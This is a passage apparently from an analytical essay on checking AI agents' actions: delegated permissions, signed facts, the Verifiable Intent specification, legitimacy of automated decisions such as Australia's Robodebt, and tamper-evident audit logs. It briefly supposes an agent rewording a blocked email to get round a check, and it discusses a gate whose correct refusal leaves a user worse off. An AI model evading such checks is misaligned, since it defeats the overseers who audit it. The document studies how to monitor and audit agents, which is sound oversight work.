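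They also rated three ways of setting up agents, two based on published specifications and documentation and one hypothetical. None met R3 or R4. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call passes a permission check, but an agent that calls another uses the permissions of its own role, not a narrower version of what the user allowed. In such a system, the sub-agent's limit of 100 euros might exist only in its instructions. Nobody tested these ratings by attacking the systems.

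### Who vouches for the facts

Permission often depends on facts about the world. Suppose an office may pay a tenant's moving costs only if she has a new lease and her income is below 1,800 euros a month. The agent requesting the money can report that she meets both conditions, but its report is not independent confirmation.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that whoever holds a fact should sign it. A pharmacist similarly relies on a licensing body to confirm that a doctor may prescribe. The agent first tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the facts that must be confirmed. The agent then asks whoever holds each fact, such as the tax office for income or the landlord for a lease. Each signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.

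The agent takes the answers back to the hub, which makes these checks in order:

1. Each signature is valid and comes from a source the hub already knows.
2. Each answer carries the identifier of this request.
3. No answer has expired.
4. No required answer is missing.

A policy engine applies the office's rule to the signed facts only after that. The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the tax office's or the landlord's key. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent may release new software only if separate services confirm that its tests passed, that at least two people approved the code, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

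A signature shows only that the tax office gave this answer, which could still be false. The tenant's income might also change after the tax office signs, a risk that a short expiry time reduces but doesn't remove. And an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each meet the rules. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges all three limits and adds that collecting signatures may be too burdensome for routine actions.

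This method also reveals the tenant's income to the hub, which only has to check that the income is below 1,800 euros. The zero-knowledge scheme for permissions by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández would keep the figure private.

The proof covers the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy. If it left out the agent, another agent could reuse it. If it left out the request, a proof made for hiring a van could authorise a different payment. If it left out the circumstances, it could still pass after they had changed. If it left out the policy, it would not show that the action was permitted. The system that receives the proof also has to reject old or repeated ones, because a copy of a valid proof is also valid. The prototype ties each proof to an agent, a planned action, a one-time number and a time, but it does not yet cover the circumstances.

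As Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define it, the proof shows that the agent knows private data that satisfy the policy, but it doesn't tie those data to the body that holds them. An agent could invent an income of 1,450 euros and prove that it is below 1,800. So for facts like this, the proof can't replace the tax office's signature. But the two could be combined. The tax office would sign the income, and the agent would prove that it has a signed figure below the limit without revealing the figure.

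Permission for an action also doesn't show that the system carried it out. The agent might have valid proof that it may pay 45 euros, and the payment software might still send 450. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem that needs further evidence, such as a signed receipt or a secure enclave. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub can make the payment itself, which removes the agent from the last step, but the office then has to trust the hub.

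### Limits kept and intent met

Suppose every check passes and the sub-agent hires a small van for 45 euros. The tenant wanted one big enough for her wardrobe. The sub-agent stayed within its limits but didn't do what she wanted.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that whether a payment stays under 100 euros and whether the tenant wants the van are different questions, and that only the first has a definite answer. The payment system can predict both beforehand and confirm the first afterwards, but nothing fully confirms the second. Her intention was in her head and has no formal definition that a program could test. Her feedback is only a rough guide, because she may keep the small van when complaining is too much trouble, or resent a suitable one because it rained all day.

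They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the stated limits separately from a probability that the action matches what the user wanted. This is good advice, because a single "verified" would hide the difference. But the claim that nobody can ever confirm intent goes too far for ordinary cases. If the tenant asked for a van on the first of May and it came on the second, the agent clearly got it wrong.

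Feedback can also expose a bad estimate. Suppose an agent gives each of 200 bookings a 90% chance of being what the tenants wanted, so about 20 should be wrong. If tenants reject 70, the estimate was almost certainly too high, unless many of them changed their minds. But few rejections wouldn't show that the estimate was right, because tenants who say nothing may have put up with the wrong van.

The agent should also act only if the probability that the action is right is at least $L/(V+L)$, where $V$ is the gain from a right action and $L$ is the loss from a wrong one. This is the same threshold as for accepting a report after a sample check. Suppose a suitable booking saves the tenant trouble worth 20 euros. If cancelling a wrong one takes 5 euros' worth of her time, a probability of 20% is enough. If she can't cancel and loses the full 45 euros, the probability must be at least 69%.

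Bhatia and Neuman want the threshold to depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. The example partly supports them, but the size of the loss also matters. A 2-euro bus ticket may be non-refundable, but buying the wrong one hardly matters. The agent could also ask the tenant first, which would often be best, but people who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them, so an office that asks about everything gets less protection from each answer.

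An estimate of intent is hard to pass on to another company. If the housing agent tells the hire firm's agent that it is 92% sure the tenant wants this van, the firm can't check the figure without the conversation behind it, and sending that conversation would reveal private details, perhaps including why she is moving. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score sent on its own is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it without checking.

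### Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, an open specification it developed with Google for purchases by AI agents. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. It links the user's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant, so all sides can refer to the same record in a dispute.

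The specification uses three layers of signed credentials, which resemble the chain of grants at the housing office. According to Legal Context Protocol, the first ties a consumer's identity to a payment method, is signed by the issuer and lasts about a year. The second is an authorisation signed by the user, with limits such as an amount. The third concerns the agent's action. Software can then verify the chain and check the limits, as Docs.rs' *Verifiable Intent* explains for one independent implementation.

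The format allows selective disclosure. The signer signs a salted hash of each item, and the holder reveals only the items that a recipient needs. For example, a merchant could check the spending limit without seeing the rest of the user's instructions. If the user is present, the record shows that she approved the shopping cart. If the agent buys on its own, the merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

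Bhatia and Neuman object to the name "Verifiable Intent" because it could lead auditors, regulators and customers to believe that somebody has solved the problem of checking what a user wanted. They have no objection to the cryptography. The specification enforces limits on the amount, the merchant and the time, and it carries the user's open-ended instructions with no claim that it enforces them.

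The complaint is fair. Fourez starts the announcement by asking how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more", and a record of permission can't show that. Suppose a customer signs a limit of 200 euros and asks for a warm winter coat, and the agent buys a thin one for 180 euros. The signatures are valid and the price is within the limit, but the customer didn't get what they asked for. The project's short description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026), is more accurate: "Open specification for cryptographic agent authorization in commerce".

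Still, the record would help this customer in a dispute, because a signed copy of "warm winter coat" is good evidence that she didn't ask the agent for a thin one. A person would have to judge whether the coat fits those words.

The name may last, because others are building on the specification. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced it would draw on Verifiable Intent and a Google payment protocol for its own specifications on agent purchases.

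### When a correct refusal hurts the user

A gate can correctly block an action and still leave the user worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an AI assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market. The user will lose this money if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's AI agent then demands her full bank history and biometric identification. This exceeds the permission, so the gate stops the process. The user's data stays private, but she loses the deposit and the flat and receives only an error message.

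Someone handling the application herself could have argued with the agency, asked for a manager, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Standard measures of a gate's quality don't count the lost deposit. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies rarely report how often a gate blocks legitimate actions, but even that figure wouldn't include the deposit, because the refusal was correct.

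Bhatia and Neuman propose that every permission with real-world effects should include instructions for undoing them. If an agent may reserve a van, for example, its token should also include permission to cancel the reservation and instructions on when to do so. The instructions have to be in the token because another company's agent may never see the rest of the plan. Bhatia and Neuman borrow the idea from database engineering, where a long process can pair each step with one that reverses it.

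Developers could become careless if reversing a wrong booking costs nothing, because they would have little reason to prevent the next one. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want each reversal to count against the agent that caused it. They present this danger as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in systems of this kind.

A token can't recover a forfeited deposit. For such losses, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to consult the user before it stops and briefly summarise what is complete, what is pending and what she can't get back. She could then decide whether to give up the deposit or the data.

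This is better than an error message, but a dishonest agency could exploit it by taking the deposit first and then asking for far more data than it needs, knowing that many people would give in to save their money. The summary should also tell the user that the demand goes beyond what the application requires, and suggest that she challenge it. Better still, the assistant could ask for a complete list of required documents before paying. If the list included biometric identification, the gate could refuse while the user still had her deposit.

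## Checking legitimacy: the right body, the right procedure, a way to object

Whether a city may let a program decide who gets housing benefit is a question of legitimacy, and even a complete chain of signed permissions doesn't answer it. Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses.

### Acceptance and justification

Legitimacy in the sociological sense is people's belief that an authority is rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered these authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more. Respondents' views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the police or judge had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

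Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman looked for similar effects with algorithms in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). They showed people short descriptions of decisions by companies and varied the stakes, the data, the outcome and the safeguards. Notices and impact assessments generally didn't make a decision seem more legitimate. An appeal process made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but most of this benefit disappeared if the decision relied on arbitrary or morally dubious factors.

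These beliefs respond to real features of a decision, so they are some evidence. But the participants only read that an appeal existed and couldn't find out whether it worked. A housing office whose appeals panel rejected every appeal might win the same approval, at least for a while. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) call a related danger "legitimacy before protection": a government that publishes lists of its AI systems and a plan for governing them may gain trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They propose this as a risk to test and haven't shown that it happens.

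In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, whatever they believe. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, as with the slave of a kind master. His remedy for public power is to let people contest it effectively. This requires decisions with reasons that someone could dispute, a channel for objecting, and a forum that gives objections a proper hearing. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he adds the test that someone who gets an unwelcome decision should be able to think of it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

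On this view, an AI agent that has calculated every award correctly so far can still leave tenants under arbitrary power if nobody can make the office change an answer. But relying on contestation favours people with time, money and knowledge of the rules, and housing benefit applicants often have little of these. A right to object is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy until someone checks whether tenants can use it.

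The philosopher Seth Lazar applies the normative question to algorithmic systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are, which he calls "automatic authorities". As Abiri summarises the argument, whoever designs or runs such a system owes the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether its power over them is legitimate. Abiri adds that where explaining each output isn't feasible, published principles, plain-language letters about serious decisions and a predictable second review can substitute. These may be enough for search rankings, but a tenant who loses her benefit needs the reason for her own case, because she can't tell from general principles which fact to dispute.

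### Outcome, procedure and structure

Theorists also disagree about which part of a decision has to be legitimate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) distinguishes three parts. The outcome is how a decision distributes opportunities and burdens. The procedure covers whether people know the criteria, can give their view and can object. The structure covers who sets the system's goals and which groups have a say in its development.

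In Ahn's example, an AI system recommends job applicants from each group at the same rate, but applicants can't correct its results, and people with disabilities couldn't take part in developing it. The equal rates may satisfy someone who looks only at outcomes, but the procedure and structure are defective. An open and friendly procedure also can't justify a system that puts one group at a disadvantage for years.

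At the housing office, an auditor could examine outcomes by comparing refusal rates for tenants with regular and irregular wages. A case file shows much of the procedure. Structure is harder to check. Somebody decided that the agent should aim for fast decisions rather than look for allowances that tenants had forgotten to claim, but no tenant's file records who. There is also no agreed standard for how much say tenants should have had. A verifier can still check the legal part of structure, which is whether the body that set up the system had the power to do so.

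### Six questions about the letter

The agent's letter grants the tenant 340 euros a month. We can check whether that decision is legitimate by asking smaller questions that can be answered with evidence, though not all by the same people or institutions.

| Question | Evidence | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal basis? | The benefit law, and any law on automated decisions | A court; the legislature can create a basis for the future |
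| Did the right body delegate the power? | The minutes of the housing committee's vote | An auditor can look for the vote; a court decides whether it was valid |
| Did the office tell the tenant? | The letter, and proof that it arrived | The tenant, or an ombudsman who investigates complaints |
| Did it give her reasons? | The explanation in the letter | The tenant knows whether she could follow it; a court or data protection authority decides whether it was enough |
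| Can an independent reviewer change the result? | The reviewer's legal powers, and what the office did after earlier rulings | A court; an ombudsman or auditor can check past cases |
| Has anyone ever succeeded? | Records of appeals and their results | An auditor, an ombudsman or the legislature |

The letter fails the second question, because the committee never voted to let the agent decide. Real cases may be less clear, such as when an old resolution allows "officers of the housing department" to decide claims. An auditor can find the resolution, but only a court can settle whether it covers the agent.

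In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter stating the amount that would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a decision to cancel the rest of the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making that decision. Under a similar rule, a court might find that nobody had decided to grant the tenant her 340 euros, even though she had the grant in writing.

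The Allens Hub (2023), a research centre in Sydney, recommends that the deciding body document how each automated decision falls within its legal mandate, and that it bear the burden of proving this. If the minutes are missing, the delegation can't be confirmed or ruled out. With the burden of proof on the office, that uncertainty would count in favour of a tenant who challenged a refusal.

An agency's duty to notify people is weaker if nobody outside the agency can enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable right. If an official forgets to send the notice,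 they may have to answer to a superior, but the person who should have received it can't rely on the notice requirement in court.

A policy can also allow appeals without requiring notice. A 2024 US federal memorandum provided for notice, an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues report that its April 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out. Someone who doesn't know that AI was involved can still appeal, but is unlikely to ask what data the system used.

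For the fifth question, a right to review isn't enough if the reviewer can't replace the decision. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some automated decisions in Australia can only order a new assessment, which the same system then carries out. If a software fault made the housing agent misread the tenant's rent, the agent could repeat the error after every successful appeal, unless the tribunal could set the award itself.

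The sixth question tests whether a remedy that exists on paper works. Suppose one in ten appeals deserves to succeed. The probability that a fair panel would still reject 50 appeals in a row is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%,$$

so such a record would be strong evidence against the panel. But if all 50 tenants had misunderstood the benefit rules, rejecting them would be right, so someone has to read a few of the files. A record with no appeals at all is even less informative, because tenants may be satisfied or may not know that they can appeal.

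### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can fail several of these checks for years. From 2015 the government used automated data matching to look for benefit overpayments. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's income over a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and treated any difference from what she had reported as a possible debt.

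Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, lost her job, and received benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars in all 26 fortnights. Take an invented benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100. With no income she was entitled to the full 500 dollars, but at 1,000 dollars she would have been entitled to only 50. The scheme would therefore demand

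$$13 \times (500-50) = 5{,}850 \text{ dollars}$$

from someone who owed nothing.

If her income had been the same every fortnight, averaging would have given the right figure. The department still wouldn't have had evidence for the debt, because an annual total doesn't show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme also left people to disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. Some of the demands may therefore have been for the right amount but still unlawful.

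Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off 1.75 billion Australian dollars, and a later settlement raised the cost to about 2.4 billion.

Officials had doubts about the legal basis before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how, in January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, that the scheme might need a change in the law. On 20 February the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility. The royal commission into Robodebt later found that the proposal put to cabinet was misleading. Checking the first question at that point would have required only a clear written answer from a government lawyer.

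The letters that people received gave no explanation of the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could hardly tell whether it was wrong. Some appealed anyway, and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions that explained why the scheme was unlawful. (He is also the source of the figures above, so his article is partly about his own role, but the courts and the royal commission reached the same conclusion about the law.)

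The Department of Human Services neither appealed these decisions nor followed their reasoning in other cases. Not appealing kept the decisions private, because an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made them public (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). The official in charge of the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key ruling (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister, citing the commission, says there were at least 424 tribunal cases on income averaging. Even if the department lost all of them, that is about one case for every 1,900 debts.

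Robodebt would therefore have passed the last two questions, because an independent reviewer could change a result and people had succeeded. But when one person won, the agency did not correct everyone else's debts. A verifier should also ask whether the agency changed its practice after losing, or at least appealed so that a higher body could settle the point.

Other institutions missed the problem too. Carney reports that the ombudsman didn't examine whether the scheme was legal, and that parliamentary committees lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the flaw. The Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in November 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020.

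The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which match the six questions. It recommended that proposals for new policies state whether they need a change in the law. Where the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions that matter for social security law or policy. The commission also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

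Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme that has all of Robodebt's features except the illegality, for example one with a serious mathematical error. He concludes that individuals could now get their own cases corrected, but sees much less protection against harm to everyone else. People might not even learn how the scheme worked, because the government refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law may require agencies to disclose that they automate decisions, but not how. Courts also could not stop the scheme for illegality, the ground that ended Robodebt.

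### When a score is already a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main law on automated decisions. It covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

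An organisation might try to avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

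The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court held that calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies on it that strongly. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

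The ruling didn't by itself make SCHUFA's scores unlawful, since one of the exceptions could apply. But the German court seriously doubted that German law provided the necessary basis. The relevant provision regulated the use of scores, not their calculation, and a legal basis for one step of a decision may not cover the step before it.

The same reasoning probably applies within a single office. If the housing agent recommends refusals and a caseworker signs almost all of them without looking, her signature doesn't turn them into human decisions. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

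A second case concerned what a person must be told about an automated decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that an Austrian phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for instance, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that wouldn't be a concise and intelligible explanation.

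"We used a monthly rent of 568 euros; a higher rent would have given you a higher award" would be a much better explanation for the tenant than the formula for housing benefit. She would see at once that the figure is wrong, because her rent is 586 euros. This kind of explanation exposes wrong facts much more easily than unlawful rules, and it wouldn't tell her that the committee had never voted.

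If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The authority or court, rather than the company, therefore judges the claim to secrecy and checks the information that the affected person can't see.

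The EU AI Act also has rules on oversight and explanation, but they offer the tenant little for now. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits as high-risk. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and authorities will have to assign competent overseers and inform the people affected. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

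The Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) is in a different chapter from these duties, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems seem to be among those postponed. Until a court clarifies this, the tenant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Whether human review changes anything

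Human review, which all these rules treat as a safeguard, protects no one if the reviewer approves everything. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The explanations for this low rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the program was objective.

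Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out the rules on personal data in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The rules therefore lacked the required legal basis, and staff could not have fixed that by being more careful.

Reviewers do better in some settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child neglect and abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records to judge by.

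Experiments also give little support to the idea that people always defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been more careful because they took part after a national scandal over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits, in which algorithms had played a role.

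Ben Green is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues from the available research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and leaves a junior employee to take the blame. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

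That is a reasonable demand, and the Allegheny study suggests that some agencies could meet it. How often reviewers change a decision isn't enough to show whether they are catching the errors. If caseworkers change 2% of the housing agent's drafts, they may be catching every error if 2% of the drafts are wrong, but they are missing at least four-fifths of the errors if 10% are wrong.

To find out which, the office could mix 50 drafts with known errors into the caseworkers' normal work and stop them before they went out. If the caseworkers corrected only 10, the review would be catching about 20% of such errors. The test should include errors in the tenant's favour and errors that can't be found without opening the original documents, because even a careful reviewer will miss a misread rent if she sees only the agent's summary.

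### Can anyone verify legitimacy?

Some people would object that a verifier can't establish legitimacy. People disagree about what makes power rightful, and no test can settle that disagreement. Whoever certifies a decision as legitimate is also exercising power, so someone could ask for proof of the certifier's legitimacy, and so on without end. On this view, the best a society can do is keep every decision open to challenge.

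The usual reply is that one can check necessary conditions without having a complete theory. Suppose a decision is legitimate ($L$) only if it has a legal basis ($C_1$), a valid delegation ($C_2$), and so on:

$$L \;\Rightarrow\; C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n.$$

A decision must meet every condition to be legitimate, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee that it is. The Federal Court didn't need a theory of rightful rule to deal with Robodebt, because the debts had no legal basis.

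This reply is mostly convincing, but the conditions are open to dispute. After a flood, a city might pay for emergency housing before the committee could meet, and few people would call those payments illegitimate. If an office leaves out an explanation, it may be able to correct the defect with a second letter. Whether a condition is necessary depends on the law and on how serious the decision is, so the verifier has to state which standard it used.

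The conditions also don't cover everything people mean by legitimacy. A legislature could pass a law that denies housing benefit to an unpopular group, and the agent could apply it with a valid delegation, a clear letter that passes all six questions, and a working appeal. Whether such a law is rightful is a matter for constitutional courts, elections and public argument, and people can still disagree after the final court ruling.

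Checking and contesting also depend on each other, so the objection is wrong to treat them as alternatives. A tenant can't contest the delegation unless somebody can find out whether the committee voted, and perhaps nobody would have looked for a vote if a tenant hadn't complained. Still, the regress that the objection describes is a reason for a verifier to be modest about its verdict. A tribunal can see from "No defect found in the legal basis, delegation or notice" what it still has to examine, whereas a certificate marked "legitimate" could discourage it from examining anything.

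## The records that later checks depend on

A tenant who contests a decision needs to know how the housing office reached it, but the letter she receives contains little about that. A refusal sent eight days after the request for a payslip reads the same as one sent after fifteen. The bank statement looks the same whether the agent paid for a van before or after the manager revoked its permission. The agent can also cite the tax office's record without opening it. A caseworker can check the sum from the letter and the tenant's papers, but compliance, authorisation and much of provenance depend on earlier events that the output doesn't show. The origin of the enzyme finding is undetermined for the same reason.

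Such checks need an audit trail, the stored record from which someone can later reconstruct an action and its circumstances.

### What the record of one decision must hold

For the letter that grants the tenant 340 euros a month, the office would have to keep at least this:

| Item | Example | A later question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Hash of the model's weights | Did the approved model write the letter? |
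| Instructions | Standing instructions and the prompt for this case | Did somebody tell the agent to decide, or only to draft? |
| Inputs | Tenancy agreement, payslips, application form | Did the agent have the right rent? |
| Sources | The tax record, with the time of retrieval | Did the agent open the record it cites? |
| Policy version | Benefit rules as of 1 March | Which rules applied? |
| Permission | The grant, and the minutes of the vote behind it | Could the agent decide this claim? |
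| Action | This text, to this address | Did the letter go to the right place? |
| Result | The mailroom's confirmation | Did the letter leave the building? |
| Time | The time of each step, from a clock the agent can't set | Did the office keep to its time limits? |

Audit records can easily leave out the details of an action. A September 2026 draft standard for agent identity requires seven fields in every audit record. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A log with only these fields could show that the agent sent a letter without showing that it went to the address where the tenant's partner opens the post.

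### How a log reveals tampering

Records are of little use if the office can quietly rewrite them. Suppose it asks another tenant for a payslip on 10 March and refuses his application on 18 March, a week too early under the 14-day rule. He complains on 20 March. The log has three entries: $e_1$ for the request, $e_2$ for the refusal and $e_3$ for the complaint. Each entry after the first includes the hash of the one before it:

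$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(e_2, h_1), \qquad h_3 = H(e_3, h_2).$$

The office signs the latest hash, $h_3$, and sends a copy to an outside party, such as its auditor.

A manager now changes the date of the request to 3 March, which would make the refusal appear lawful. The hash of the first entry changes, so it no longer matches the $h_1$ stored in the second. If she corrects the second entry, its hash changes too and no longer matches the one stored in the third. She can repair the chain by recomputing every hash, but this changes the final hash, so the old signature is no longer valid. The office holds the signing key, though, so she may be able to sign the new hash too. The altered log would then pass every internal check, and only a comparison with the auditor's copy of $h_3$ would reveal the change.

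The copy protects only the entries that existed when the office sent it. If the office sends one every night, the manager has until that night's copy is sent to alter a new entry without being detected. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, a proposal for internet standards (Kamimura, 2026), suggests hourly or daily copies, depending on the risk. A mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, but if the auditor has a copy for every day, the first one that doesn't match narrows it down.

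A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the agent had entered 3 March as the date of the request from the start, every hash would match and the auditor's copy would contain the same false date. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent refuses a third tenant by email and makes no entry, every hash will still match. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

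Hash trees and sequence numbers can show that nobody removed an entry from a log after an outside party received a copy of the hash. Kamimura claims that they can also prove the log complete, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbering. To find such actions, the office needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mailroom's register of outgoing letters.

### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

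Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the conclusion that an auditor should be able to reach and work back to the records it requires. They write a defensible verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the evidence against changes. At the housing office, a verdict might read: "The office refused the application on 18 March, after the rule check had blocked a first attempt on 10 March. The refusal complied with rule 12, version 2. The agent sent it under a grant from the manager, and the evidence is a signed log with a hash chain."

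Each part of the verdict depends on a condition:

- **Action recoverability:** the log contains every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries covers all the actions, yet an auditor can reconstruct none of them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Suppose a check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewords it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was trying to get round the check.
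- **Policy checkability:** the log has the fields that a program needs to evaluate the policy.
- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can trace the action back to the person who started the task. A log that names only the sub-agent that booked the van isn't enough.
- **Evidence integrity:** the log has some protection against changes. The scale runs from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed.

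The highest level of integrity wouldn't have stopped the manager with the signing key, because it doesn't require an outside copy. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it reaches a threshold on each condition, but they don't say how high the thresholds should be.

They also prove a simple result about missing fields. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that policy $\pi$ requires and $F(\mathcal{L})$ the relevant fields that log $\mathcal{L}$ contains. Then

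$$F_\pi \not\subseteq F(\mathcal{L}) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot,$$

where $\bot$ means undetermined (the paper's word is "undecidable"). Recording more events doesn't help if none of them has the missing field. As a general rule, this is slightly too strict. Suppose a payment must be at most 500 euros and have the manager's approval. If the log shows a payment of 800 euros, the agent broke the rule, even if the log has no field for approvals. A missing field prevents a finding of compliance, but not always a finding of violation.

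Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. With such faults, the projects' records are unlikely to be trustworthy, but the scan didn't test the records.

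One gate checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which hardly matters when a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. In testing, the gate blocked all 48 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify which component acted but not the full chain of delegation.

The third set concerned missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals, similar to watermarks, in the text of four to six cooperating agents, then tried to identify which agent wrote each part. They attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the score for attributing text to agents was only 21.5–24.5%, although other methods scored at most 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17–25% of the time, so such a result would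 be weak evidence against any one agent. Nian and colleagues have not yet tested all five conditions in a complete audit of one deployed system.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

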